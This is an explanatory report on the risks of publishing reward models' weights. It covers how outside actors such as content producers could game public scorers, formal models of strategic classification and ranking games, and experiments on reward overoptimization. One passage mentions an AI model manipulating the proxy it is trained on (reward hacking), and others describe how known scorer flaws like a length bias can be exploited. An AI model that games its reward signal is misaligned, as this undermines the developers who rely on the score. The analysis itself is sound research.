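# Public reward models as targets for optimization by outside actors

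## Reward models, public scores and who might aim at them

A reward model is trained to predict how good people would judge an AI output to be, usually an answer to a prompt, and gives its prediction as a numerical score. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, use these scores to train their models, choose among several answers, sort data and compare models. Reward models are part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare outputs, a reward model learns from their comparisons, and a language model then learns to produce outputs that score well.

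Some developers keep their reward models private, while others publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that anyone can download and run it. Publication lets outsiders check what a model rewards, but it also lets them tailor their output to score well, much as website owners have long written pages to rank well in search engines. It is an open question how much of this tailoring results from publication, how much less reliable it makes the score as a sign of quality, and what benefits openness brings in return.

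### From pairs of answers to a score

Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer to an open-ended question. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes people's recorded preferences as the proxy, or measurable substitute, that developers use instead. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes that a reward model learn from feedback what to achieve, while a second system learns how to achieve it. The proposal assumes that a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks people find it easier to judge a result than to produce one.

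To give feedback, an annotator usually reads a prompt and two answers and picks one. The developer typically takes a language model, replaces its last layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number, and trains the model on many of these choices. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes this as the standard design, with sizes from 350 million to about 70 billion parameters. The small models run on an ordinary desktop computer.

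The Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons, connects the scores to the choices. Write r(x, y) for the score of answer y to prompt x, y_w for the answer that the annotator picked and y_l for the other one. Then

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function σ turns any difference in score into a probability. If a reward model scores one answer 2.0 and another 1.0, the gap is 1 and the predicted probability that people will choose the first answer is about 73%. A gap of 3 gives 95%, and equal scores give 50%. In training, the developer adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimizing −log P over all the pairs. If the annotator chose the answer scored 2.0, the loss on this pair is 0.31 and training widens the gap a little. If the annotator chose the other answer,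 the loss is 1.31 and training pushes the scores in the opposite direction, nearly three times as strongly.

The predicted choice between two answers depends only on the gap between their scores. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to one prompt leaves all the predicted choices unchanged, so the data never fix where zero lies for that prompt, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes in discussing the formula. Anyone who compares scores across prompts, for instance by keeping every text that scores above 2, therefore relies on the model's extrapolation rather than on annotators' judgments. The same is true for text unlike the training pairs, which the model still scores but with little evidence to support the result.

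The model also learns any other difference between chosen and rejected answers, including differences its developers didn't intend. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists length among the known faults. Longer answers score higher because they more often contain what the annotator was looking for, and developers have to correct for this explicitly. The guide also lists the use of a single number for every dimension of quality, which lets caution make up for a lack of usefulness. An outsider who knows about such faults could exploit them.

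### What developers do with the scores

Reward models were originally used for training. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

Best-of-n selection needs no training. For each prompt, the developer generates n answers, scores them all and keeps the top one. A larger n optimizes more strongly for the score. Suppose one answer in a hundred has a flaw that makes the scorer rate it above every sound answer. The chance of selecting a flawed answer is 1% when the developer generates one answer, about 15% with 16 answers and 63% with 100. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) observes that best-of-n sampling is also a common way to build new preference data. When a reward model selects the answers, its errors can therefore pass into the data for the next reward model.

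In filtering, the developer scores a large amount of text, keeps whatever passes a threshold and trains on that. Evaluators use the scores to compare models, or to test a reward model for bias by giving it two texts that differ only in viewpoint. Much of the comparison of chatbots now uses AI judges, which are general language models that a developer prompts to pick the better of two answers.

In training and best-of-n selection, a reward model mostly scores outputs from the developer's own model. Filters and evaluations often score text written by someone else, who may have their own reasons for wanting a high score.

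### Three degrees of disclosure

A developer may publish only a description of its criteria, such as the instructions it gives annotators. An outsider can write text to fit the description, but cannot measure how well it succeeds or find the faults that the description leaves out, such as the bonus for length. If the description is an honest account of quality, text written to fit it may well be good.

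If a reward model is available through an API, an interface that takes in text and returns a score, an outsider can raise the score by trial and error without understanding why it changes. They can submit twenty versions of a paragraph, keep the best, vary that one and submit again. But the owner sees the requests and can limit them, charge for them, refuse some customers or replace the model overnight.

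An owner who releases a scorer's weights for download gives up those controls, and only a scorer released this way is a public reward model in the strict sense. An outsider can score as much text as its computers allow, unmonitored, and can keep using its copy after the owner withdraws the scorer. The outsider can also connect the scorer directly to a training run, and can use the weights to compute which small changes to a text are likely to raise the score most. An API customer would have to find those changes by trial and error.

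A small experiment in *Why reward models are key for alignment*, a 2024 post in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, shows how little effort it takes to get a first look at a reward model. Lambert ran a freely downloadable reward model on a sentence as it grew, piece by piece. The fragment "I love to walk the dog, what do you" scored 2.377, while the finished question, with "like?" at the end, scored 1.298. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap implies a 75% probability that people prefer the unfinished version. Fragments like this are probably far from anything the model's annotators compared, so the result is weak evidence about its ordinary accuracy. It does suggest that an outsider who searches only for high scores will find text like this.

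### Who aims at the score and who decides by it

Two kinds of outside actor have a reason to want high scores. Other model developers use a ready-made reward model instead of thousands of hours of annotation. Content producers, such as publishers and marketers, include anyone whose text earns more when a machine ranks it highly or lets it through. The relying party, by contrast, is whoever uses the score to decide something, such as a search engine, a developer choosing training data or the reader of a leaderboard.

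A reward model gives the same text the same score before and after publication, however many people study it. But publication changes the texts that people give it to score, and this makes the scores less reliable only where someone still uses them to make decisions.

A small company might download a public reward model and train its chatbot against it for too long. The chatbot's scores would keep rising while its answers got worse, a pattern known as over-optimization, which experimenters have measured in some detail. The company and its customers are harmed by the mistake. Others who apply the reward model to their own outputs still get predictions as good as before, because they aren't scoring the company's answers. Here the outside actor and the relying party are the same firm, so it has good reason to notice the problem. It can ask people to read the answers, or check them with a held-out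 scorer that it didn't use in training. But if the company enters its chatbot on a leaderboard that ranks models by the same reward model, the leaderboard's readers will rely on a score that no longer tracks quality, and the company will benefit from their error.

A producer who floods a shared filter does a different kind of damage. Suppose a dozen developers sort web text with the same public quality filter, and of the 1,000 pages that pass, 900 are good. A producer with a copy of the filter generates 1,000 worthless pages and adjusts them until they pass. Now 2,000 pages pass and 900 are good, so the chance that a passing page is good falls from 90% to 45%. The developers bear the loss although none of them optimized anything, and the producer has no reason to stop, because it only wanted its pages admitted. If the developers notice and drop the filter, the bad pages can no longer get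 in by that route, but the developers lose a tool that used to work.

The risk thus depends only partly on how much of a reward model is disclosed. If developers use the model solely in their own training runs, a content producer has nothing to gain by optimizing for it, even if its weights are public. The producer does have something to gain once the same model is used to decide what enters a widely used training set.

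### Goodhart's law

This general worry is known as Goodhart's law, which is usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) traces the law to a 1975 remark by Charles Goodhart about monetary economics, which Keith Hoskin reworded in 1996 and Marilyn Strathern popularized the following year. AI researchers had encountered the problem well before chatbots. Leike and colleagues cite BLEU, a published formula for grading machine translations, as a measure that yields degenerate results when a system optimizes it directly.

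The adage covers several mechanisms, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, sorted them into four, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarizes:

- Regressional: the proxy differs from the goal, so whoever picks the top scores also picks some lucky errors.
- Extremal: the proxy and the goal go together over the ordinary range and part company at the extremes.
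- Causal: the proxy merely accompanies the goal, and pushing on one does nothing for the other. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may learn to reward length, and selection then produces longer answers that are no better.
- Adversarial: someone with aims of their own games the proxy.

A laboratory that keeps its reward model private will still encounter lucky errors, extremes and mistaken causes in its own training runs. Publishing the model exposes more developers to these problems. It also helps enable the adversarial form, because that form requires someone who wants a high score and knows enough about the scorer to get one. Disclosure provides that knowledge, though it may not be the only source, or even the main one, since a patient outsider can also learn from observed rankings.

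*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* also uses "adversarial" to describe an AI model that manipulates the proxy used to train it. The researchers did not expect their results to capture this behavior, because they judged the models in their experiments too weak for it. A marketer who has downloaded a quality filter can target it without more capable AI.

A measure can also become less useful while quality keeps rising. Majka and El-Mhamdi write the proxy as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ the error, and represent optimization as keeping only the items whose proxy score exceeds a threshold m, then raising m. If G and ξ are independent and normally distributed around zero, with variances of 4 and 1, their formulas give, for large m, an average goal of about 0.8m among the remaining items and a correlation between M and G of about 4.5/m. Doubling the threshold therefore roughly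 doubles average quality and halves the correlation. The remaining items get better on average, but the score becomes less useful for identifying the best of them, an outcome Majka and El-Mhamdi call benign.

In Majka and El-Mhamdi's second example, by contrast, the errors have a heavy tail, meaning that huge errors are not especially rare, and the huge errors go with low quality. As the threshold rises, the average quality of the survivors falls towards its minimum, an outcome they call strong. Which example a real reward model resembles depends on its errors, which people who rely on the model can seldom observe directly. Both examples describe selection among existing items and include no opponent, a gap that Majka and El-Mhamdi leave for future work. A producer with access to the scorer can deliberately create new items with a large ξ, so good behaviour of the errors on ordinary text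 does not guarantee the same on text written for the scorer.

### Gaming and improvement

Gaming a score means raising it without raising the quality it is meant to measure. This can be hard to distinguish from improvement, which raises the score by raising that quality.

A publisher might learn that a public scorer gives higher marks to articles with citations, and tell its writers to add ten to every article. One writer looks for a source for each claim and removes two claims that have none, which clearly improves the article. Another invents ten references, which is clearly gaming. A third runs a quick search and pastes in ten real, relevant papers without reading them, but changes nothing else. It is less clear whether this makes the article better.

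Adding citations improves the answer somewhat if the score is meant to measure how easily a reader can check the claims, because the reader now has a place to start, but not if it is meant to measure accuracy. Citations went along with accuracy because careful writers tend both to cite and to check, and the third writer cited without taking the same care. Answer length is similar, since it also accompanies quality without producing it.

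The writers' motives don't distinguish these cases, since all three did it for the score. Only a separate measurement of the quality in question can do that, whether it comes from readers, fact-checkers or a held-out scorer, and someone must first decide which quality to measure. A signal can also degrade without any fall in quality. If every publisher adds real citations, the average article may become easier to check, which helps readers a little, but a relying party can no longer use the presence of citations to tell careful articles from careless ones. A person who looks only at average quality will miss this loss.

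### The argument over release in 2023

On January 2, 2023, about a month after the launch of ChatGPT, elandgre, a user of the forum LessWrong, published *On the Importance of Open Sourcing Reward Models*. In it, elandgre claimed that open reward models are imperative for building safe and aligned AI, and that companies could release theirs and still compete.

Much of the case concerns the "alignment tax", a term the post takes from the researcher Jan Leike. It refers to the worse performance, development expense or delay that may come from making a system behave as people intend. A shared reward model would save other developers the expense of building one and let them start sooner. It might also become better than any model a single company could build. The post's example is ChatGPT's trouble with counting syllables in a haiku, which could stem from a shortage of poets among the raters.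 An open project could attract poets. This argument is more speculative than the one about saving money and time, because it assumes that experts would join and contribute good data.

Releasing the model would also let many more people red-team it, that is, attack it deliberately to find its faults, while the stakes were still fairly low. They could see what it rewards, too. According to the post, "The values that govern our future should be visible to all", and single companies should not choose them out of sight. Leike and colleagues had already given a technical reason to think this useful: a reward model represents the objective separately from the behavior, so a person who understands it knows what the system is trained to achieve. But as the sentence about the dog suggests, people may not be able to read values from a set of weights.

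The post answers two objections, that open AI technology could do harm and that companies would lose their advantage. Gaming came up in the comments instead. One commenter tentatively objected that releasing the reward models would lead people to over-optimize them, that the backlash might undo the benefit, and that it would be better to release the finished chatbots. The post's author asked whether the commenter was worried that less competent organizations would over-fit their models and get worse results. The commenter then turned to writers, who could bend the meaning of words until dishonest text ranked highly, and said people currently call this SEO (search engine optimization). Another comment accepted the point and suggested keeping a second, hidden reward function for testing.

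The exchange thus confuses a company that spoils its own chatbot with a producer who spoils a filter for everyone else. The author asked about the company, and the objection is rather weak in that case because the company suffers most of the harm and can stop. The commenter's reply about SEO is harder to answer, but it holds only if somebody is using the released reward model to decide which text to rank, repeat or learn from, which nobody in the thread states.

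Lambert, then at the AI company Hugging Face, made a narrower request in April 2023. Interconnects' *Growing needs for accessing state-of-the-art reward models* calls on OpenAI, Anthropic or another leading company to give researchers API access, which would provide scores on request but not the weights. Lambert argued that the reward model filters everything a chatbot learns to say in the RLHF stage, that millions of people used the resulting products, and that outsiders had never had substantive access to this part of the process. Outside testing might also help the companies by showing them where their models were fragile. Lambert could only guess that the companies offered no such access because they thought nobody would use it, or because they feared rivals would use the scores to reproduce their chatbots. The piece mentions this danger of copying but not content producers who write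 for the score, and those producers would gain little from access limited to vetted researchers anyway.

Later that year, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) reported in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* that very few descriptions existed of what reward models could do or how developers trained and evaluated them. In early 2024, Lambert listed about ten reward models that anyone could download and run, none of them from a top laboratory. Both sides in the LessWrong thread had been arguing about public reward models when there were hardly any for outsiders to game or audit.

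## What formal models say about disclosing a scoring rule

Economists and computer scientists have long modeled how people behave when they know the rule used to judge them, mostly with school admissions, hiring and web search in mind. Their models describe gaming through specific quantities, such as how much effort it takes to change how one appears to the judge and how much people differ in their skill at it. The results only partly apply to a downloadable reward model, because outsiders can often rewrite a text with very little effort and test it on their own copy as often as they like, and the owner cannot change the copies already in circulation.

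### A rule announced in advance

The standard starting point is strategic classification. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, set it out as a game between Jury, who judges, and Contestant, who stands for everyone Jury judges. Each case has features x, and a true classifier h gives +1 if the case is qualified and −1 if it is not. Jury publishes a classifier f, which also gives +1 or −1. Contestant sees f and may change the features from x to y at a cost c(x, y), choosing

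$$\Delta(x) = \arg\max_y \,[\,f(y) - c(x,y)\,]$$

Moving from rejection to acceptance raises Contestant's payoff by 2, so Contestant makes a change only if it costs less than 2. Jury's payoff is the probability that f(Δ(x)) = h(x), meaning that its verdict on the altered features matches the correct verdict on the original ones. Jury moves first, knows the costs and must keep to the rule it has published.

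Hardt and colleagues use the example of the number of books in a household, which correlates with children's success at school. A school that selects on this number gives parents a reason to buy books nobody will read. Suppose that the children who do well are exactly those from homes with 50 books or more, that admission is worth 2 to a family, and that each extra book costs 0.1. A family will then buy at most 19 books, because 20 would cost as much as admission is worth. If the school announces a threshold of 50, every family with 31 books or more gets in. If it announces 69, a family with 50 books buys 19 more and gets in, but a family with 49 would need 20 and doesn't buy any. The school then admits exactly the children who do well, even though its rule is public.

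This accuracy requires families with between 50 and 68 books to buy more, even though their children were already qualified. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) also points out this burden. The remedy depends on the price of books. At 0.01 per book, the school has to raise its threshold to 249. If books are free, every family can reach any threshold and the count becomes useless.

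For a downloadable reward model, the most important assumption here is how hard it is to change a text. A producer with a language model can rewrite a page hundreds of times for very little money, but still loses out by making changes that defeat the page's purpose. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, using costs that roughly reflected the revenue a spammer would lose. A spammer can easily reword a message, but removing its malware link defeats its purpose. The method beat a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming and the assumed costs were partly wrong. A public filter might therefore resist gaming if it relies on things an advertiser cannot drop, but will probably do badly if it relies on length, tone or headings.

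The cost of manipulation may also change over time. In *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty*, Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh (2026) criticize earlier models for treating this cost as fixed, although current decisions can affect future costs. With a public scorer, one person might spend weeks finding a phrase that raises the score, and then everyone else can copy it.

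Hardt and colleagues consider secrecy an unreliable alternative because information leaks, and outsiders can often infer a rule from its decisions. They allow that in some cases analysis may show that good accuracy requires secrecy.

### Unequal skill at gaming

In the book example, every family faces the same prices, so gaming leaves families in their original order, apart from ties. A score loses more information when some people game it more than others. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models this with two traits. For a website, these are its real relevance to a search and its owner's skill at search engine optimization, or willingness to do it. The search engine can measure only their combined effect.

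In a simple version, the feature that the scorer sees is

$$x = q + m\,b\,g$$

where q is quality, g is gaming ability, b is the published weight on the feature and m is how strongly people respond to that weight. Let q and g be independent, each with variance 1. The variance of x is then 1 + m²b², of which quality contributes 1, so the share of the variation in x that quality explains is

$$R^2 = \frac{1}{1+m^2b^2}$$

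| Response m | Published weight b | Share explained by quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.2 |

If people don't respond to the weight, the feature measures quality perfectly. If their responsiveness m and the weight are both 1, half of the feature's variation comes from gaming. Halving the weight raises quality's share to 80%.

If everyone has the same gaming ability, the score loses no information about quality. Suppose g is 3 for every website and m and b are both 1. Every x is then 3 points too high, and the search engine can subtract 3 to recover quality exactly. If g has variance v, the share is 1/(1 + m²b²v), which equals 1 when v is zero. However, Frankel and Kartik note that a scale with a maximum can lose information even when ability is equal, because many people reach the maximum. A filter with a fixed threshold will also admit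 worse pages after everyone has gained 3 points, unless its user raises the threshold by 3.

Publishing a reward model could therefore have two opposing effects. It probably raises m, because outsiders no longer have to guess what the model rewards, but it might also reduce the differences in g. If the scorer is secret, the most successful producers may be those with the resources to work out its rule through thousands of trials, whereas anyone can run a public scorer. The formal model doesn't determine which effect is larger, and some producers would still have more skill, more computing power or fewer scruples.

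Scruples also affect whether gaming ability correlates with quality. Frankel and Kartik suggest that sellers who pay for fake reviews may also cut corners on their products, while pupils with good schooling may also get more help preparing for tests. If m and b are both 1 and the correlation between q and g is ρ, the share becomes (1 + ρ)/2, which falls to 0.25 when ρ is −0.5 and rises to 0.75 when ρ is 0.5.

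### Why a designer might underweight a good feature

A designer who wants to estimate quality from x faces a trade-off. If the estimate is bx, corrected for the average amount of gaming, the expected squared error in the independent case is

$$(1-b)^2 + m^2b^4$$

The first term is the error from giving real differences in quality too little weight, and the second is the error from the gaming that remains. A naive designer estimates the weight from data collected before anyone responded, and sets b = 1. A more careful designer collects new data after people respond, estimates the weight again, announces it, and repeats this until the announced weight matches the new estimate. Frankel and Kartik call the result a fixed point and prove that a still lower weight is better. Their example uses m = 1, and the rows for larger m follow from the same formula.

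| Response m | Error with weight 1 | Fixed-point weight and error | Best weight and error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.68, error 0.32 | 0.59, error 0.29 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 0.50, error 0.50 | 0.42, error 0.46 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.20, error 0.80 | 0.16, error 0.77 |

Ignoring the feature and giving everyone the average estimate produces an error of 1. The naive rule does no better when m = 1 and far worse when m is larger. The rule with the best weight always beats ignoring the feature, but when rewriting takes very little effort (m = 10), it removes less than a quarter of the error.

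The lower weight helps because the designer is already making the best use of the data at the fixed point. Reducing the weight slightly from there wastes almost no information, but it noticeably weakens the incentive to game the rule and so improves the data.

The designer also has to stick to the lower weight. Once people have responded to 0.59, the new data suggest a weight of 0.74, and a designer who switches to it loses the benefit. Frankel and Kartik think a dominant search engine could keep to such a policy, but one bank among many could not, because it would lose ground to rivals who used the data fully. Developers who share a public quality filter are more like the banks. Each would want to give the score its full weight, regardless of how that affected the incentives of people writing for it, so the fixed point is the more likely outcome. In these examples, the fixed point and the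 lower-weight policy differ little in error.

The fixed rule is a more serious obstacle. Frankel and Kartik advise reducing the weight most on the features that people can manipulate most easily. But a reward model combines length, tone and accuracy into a single score. A developer who downloads the model can give that score less influence, but usually has to retrain the model or correct its scores to reduce the weight on length alone.

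All this assumes that manipulation adds nothing of value. The advice can reverse if the designer also cares about g, as a college might if the ability to prepare for tests predicted later success. With m = 1 and no correlation between the traits, the advice reverses once g makes up more than about 38% of what the designer wants to predict.

### Publication as a way to get better work

Disclosing a scoring rule can benefit its publisher when some efforts to raise a score also improve quality. In *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) compared a firm that publishes its algorithm with one that keeps it opaque. In their model, improving a causal feature, such as training, makes a person more productive, while a correlational feature only accompanies productivity, as length accompanies the quality of an answer. Opacity keeps people from learning which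 correlational features affect their scores.

A made-up hiring problem shows how publishing a scoring rule can help. Half the applicants are strong and half are weak. A strong hire earns the firm 1, a weak hire loses it 2, and the job is worth 1 to any applicant. The firm has noticed that 80% of strong applicants and 20% of weak ones apply early in the morning. Applicants can also earn a demanding certificate, which would reduce a strong applicant's payoff by 0.3 and a weak one's by 1.2.

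While the rule is secret, the firm hires the early applicants, 80% of whom are strong. A strong applicant already has an 80% chance of getting the job, so the certificate would raise their expected payoff by at most 0.2. Nobody gets it, because it costs 0.3. When the firm publishes its rule, everyone applies early, so the time of application no longer helps the firm identify strong applicants, and it starts to require the certificate. Only the strong applicants pay for it, so every hire is strong. The firm's profit per applicant rises from 0.2 to 0.5.

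Disclosing the rule makes applicants worse off. A strong applicant's expected payoff falls from 0.8 to 0.7, and a weak applicant's falls from 0.2 to zero. When the rule was secret, the firm recognized most strong applicants without their having to do anything, but now they have to prove that they are strong.

*Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users*, by Wang and colleagues, shows that the firm gains from transparency under a broad set of conditions, including some in which the algorithm predicts better than before. Users may lose, though under other conditions both they and the firm gain. The main result holds even when the opaque algorithm relies largely on correlational features and people can fake those features at almost no cost.

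That seems to remove the objection about easy rewriting only if something like the certificate exists. Good producers must be able to improve some feature through effort that bad producers won't make, and the scorer must be able to detect the improvement. For a reward model that scores computer code, the feature might be whether the program passes hidden tests. For an essay it might be original reporting, but a model that sees only the text may not be able to distinguish reporting from invention. The firm in the hiring example also changes its rule once the old one stops working. If a reward model stays fixed after its release and has learned mostly surface features, it will have few other ways to distinguish good work from bad once those features are easy to imitate.

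### The case for uncertainty

*Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) takes a more favorable view of opacity, using a model with two tasks. An employer wants balanced effort on both, but the worker finds one easier and only the worker knows which. If the employer announces fixed rewards for each task, the worker concentrates on the easy one. A simple alternative is for the employer to commit to tossing a coin between two reward schemes, each of which favors one task.

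Suppose a writer must divide two units of effort between accuracy and clarity without knowing which of two pay schemes a coin flip will select. One scheme pays 1.5 per unit of effort on accuracy and 0.5 per unit on clarity, and the other reverses the rates. Putting all the effort into clarity earns 3 or 1, depending on the coin, and splitting it evenly earns 2 either way. Both choices average 2, so a writer who dislikes risk has a reason to work on both qualities, while a writer indifferent to risk does whichever is easier.

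The uncertainty has a price, since risk-averse people want compensation for bearing it. Ederer and colleagues prove that some transparent scheme is better if the worker has no private information, if the worker's aversion to risk is too weak, or if the employer doesn't care enough about balance. They also identify three settings in which the coin toss beats every transparent scheme of the kind they study:

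- The worker's private preference between the tasks is slight.
- The worker strongly dislikes risk, and the employer measures performance with little random error.
- The errors in measuring the two tasks are small or closely correlated, so there is little to gain from spreading risk across them.

The opacity is fairly limited, since the worker knows both schemes and the odds of each, just not which one will be drawn. An owner could imitate this by releasing two reward models and later drawing one to use. But an outsider who has both can test a text on each before submitting it, and keep the versions that score undeservedly well on both. Unlimited free testing therefore matters most here, because it can turn two uncertain targets into one known target. Risk aversion may also be missing, because a producer with a thousand pages, each subject to its own draw, can put all its effort into the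 easier quality and still receive close to the average reward.

Opacity can also reduce a designer's accuracy, because people who don't know the rule act on guesses that the designer has to predict. The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) describes the "price of opacity", the difference in prediction error between an opaque rule and a transparent one. In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025), people respond to a weighted average of a decision-maker's past rules because they can't see the current one. Hiding the rule can multiply the bound on the decision-maker's mistakes by 1/(1 − γ), where γ describes how much weight older rules keep, so a γ of 0.9 gives a factor of ten. This is a worst-case bound, and the typical increase in mistakes may be much smaller. The decision-maker in this model also keeps changing the rule, which makes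 people's guesses out of date. If a secret reward model never changed, this effect would probably fade.

An owner can also disclose a scoring rule partially. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026) models a designer who chooses a classifier and tells the public a set of classifiers it could be. Full disclosure is one option in this model, but not always the best. An owner who releases a reward model's weights can no longer leave people uncertain about that model, but may still hide which other checks it uses.

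### Ranking contests that never settle

In all these models, a scorer judges each person more or less separately. But in a search engine or on a leaderboard, a competitor's score matters only in comparison with the others. *The Search for Stability* (Madmon, Pipano and colleagues, 2023) models publishers who compete to be ranked first for one query. Each document is a point in a space where distance represents difference in content, and one ideal point best answers the query. Each publisher has an original document it would prefer to keep. Its payoff is its probability of being ranked first, minus λ times the distance between its new document and its original.

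Ranking the document closest to the ideal first serves users best when the documents are fixed, but it can leave publishers without a pure Nash equilibrium, a stable state in which none of them can gain by changing its document alone. Madmon and colleagues prove this for cases that include two publishers with the same starting point. In an example of this case, both original documents are at 0, the ideal is at 1, distance is the square of the gap, and λ is 0.6.

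- If both stay at 0, each has a payoff of 0.5. One of them can move to 0.1, win outright and get 0.994.
- If one is at 1 and the other at 0, the winner gets 0.4. It can retreat to 0.5, still win and get 0.85.
- If both are at 1, each gets −0.1, and either would do better by returning to 0.

Intermediate positions are also unstable. A publisher who is ahead can move back slightly and still win, one who is tied can move slightly forward to break the tie, and one who is losing might as well return to its starting position.

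In the simulations of Madmon and colleagues, two publishers started from random positions and took turns making whichever available change helped them most. Under closest-first ranking, most runs never settled. The publishers kept overtaking each other towards the ideal until one gave up and moved back towards its original document. The winner then moved back too, and the loser responded by competing again. Users got almost perfect results at the height of each race and much worse ones after each retreat.

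Smoother ranking rules give documents further from the ideal some chance of first place. Under the softmax rule, each document's chance is proportional to exp(−βd), where d is its distance from the ideal. With β = 5 and distances of 0.1 and 0.2, the closer document comes first about 62% of the time instead of always. Every softmax simulation with two publishers in the main comparison settled. With β at 5 or 10, users did better over time than under closest-first ranking, but publishers did worse. Madmon and colleagues also constructed one case in which the softmax rule, too, allows endless cycling.

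A linear rule guarantees stability. With n publishers it gives each a probability of

$$\frac{1}{n} + a\,(\text{rivals' average distance} - \text{own distance}), \qquad 0 < a \le \frac{1}{n}$$

A single function of all the documents rises whenever any publisher improves its own payoff. This function has a maximum, so publishers who change their documents only for a worthwhile gain must eventually stop. In the example with λ = 0.6, both publishers settle about 45% of the way to the ideal under the steepest linear rule. Guaranteeing that publishers eventually stop weakens their incentive to improve when there are many competitors. With 50 publishers, even a perfect page has at most a 4% chance of being ranked first.

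There are other ways to restore stability. *On the Convergence of No-Regret Dynamics in Information Retrieval Games* (Madmon, Pipano and colleagues, 2024) gives each document a share of exposure in proportion to a decreasing function of its distance. If that function is concave, meaning it falls faster as distance grows, the behavior of publishers who learn from experience stabilizes on average. Softmax's function is not concave, which is consistent with its lack of a general guarantee. *On the Power of Strategic Corpus Enrichment in Content Creation Games* (Nachimovsky and Tennenholtz, 2025) keeps the usual ranking and adds fixed documents that publishers must outrank. In its model, where publishers divide their attention among several queries, the system never needs to add more documents than there are publishers.

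For a reward model, the most important assumption in these games is how much a publisher loses by moving away from its original document. A publisher with a reputation or a specialist audience may lose a good deal by rewriting its page to suit a scorer. A spam site loses almost nothing, so its λ may be close to zero, and competition moves its page towards whatever point scores highest. This helps users if that point is also best for them. The models mostly leave out the case where it isn't, because they use the same distance to rank a document and to measure how well it serves users.

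These models also generally assume that publishers know the ranking rule. *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification* (Reinman, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2026) states this assumption explicitly and compares it to attacks by someone with full access to the ranker. The paper uses it to study the effect of ranking rules separately from the effect of publishers' mistaken beliefs, and notes that modeling publishers who don't know the rule would require a different kind of game. The assumption suits a downloadable reward model well, but it leaves out the case where the rule is secret, so there is nothing to compare disclosure with. Publishers who learned the rule from observed rankings might end up in the same cycles, so these results cannot show how much of the instability comes from disclosure.

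Knowledge of a rule can also take different forms. *When Disclosure Is Compulsory* (2026), which tests ride-hailing policies with language models as drivers, points out that studies of strategic response and information design don't treat a rule as a text that someone can read and act on. A published description is such a text, unlike a reward model's weights, but experiments are needed to show how much people gain from either kind of disclosure.

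## Experiments that train AI models against a known scorer

A developer who downloads a reward model can train a chatbot against it indefinitely. Researchers have recreated this situation many times, mostly because they worry about a developer's own reward model rather than about outsiders. The experiments show how far training can raise a score before the language model's answers get worse. Every run gives the language model unrestricted access to its scorer, so the results can't show how much optimization is caused by publishing a reward model.

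### A large reward model in place of people

Having people grade answers at every stage of training, to find when the answers stop improving, is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" scorer. They labeled 100,000 pairs of answers according to which answer it scored higher, and used 90% of the pairs to train smaller reward models, the proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model for a proxy's score and used the gold scorer to check whether the answers had improved.

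They measured the amount of optimization by how far the language model had moved from its starting point. Write π₀ for the starting model and π for the optimized one. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence averages the logarithm of how much more likely π is than π₀ to give an answer, over the answers y that π gives to prompts x, and d is its square root:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right], \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

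If the optimized model is about 55 times as likely as the starting model to give each of its answers, the KL divergence is log 55, or about 4, and d is 2.

As d grew, the gold score first rose and then fell. Setting the starting model's score to zero, the researchers found that one formula fitted best-of-n selection and another fitted reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

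The constants a and b depend on the proxy. A larger a means more improvement for the same movement, and a larger b brings the decline sooner.

In best-of-n selection, the KL divergence equals log n − (n − 1)/n. The illustrative values a = 1 and b = 0.25 show the shape of the curve.

| Answers per prompt (n) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
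| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0 |

A developer who picks the best of 16 answers gets 90% of the possible gain, and one who goes far past the peak, to 1,000 answers, loses only 5% of it. Undoing the whole gain would take about 24 million answers per prompt. Best-of-n selection is fairly forgiving because d grows so slowly with n. The researchers chose the formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it held up well when they tested it up to 60,000.

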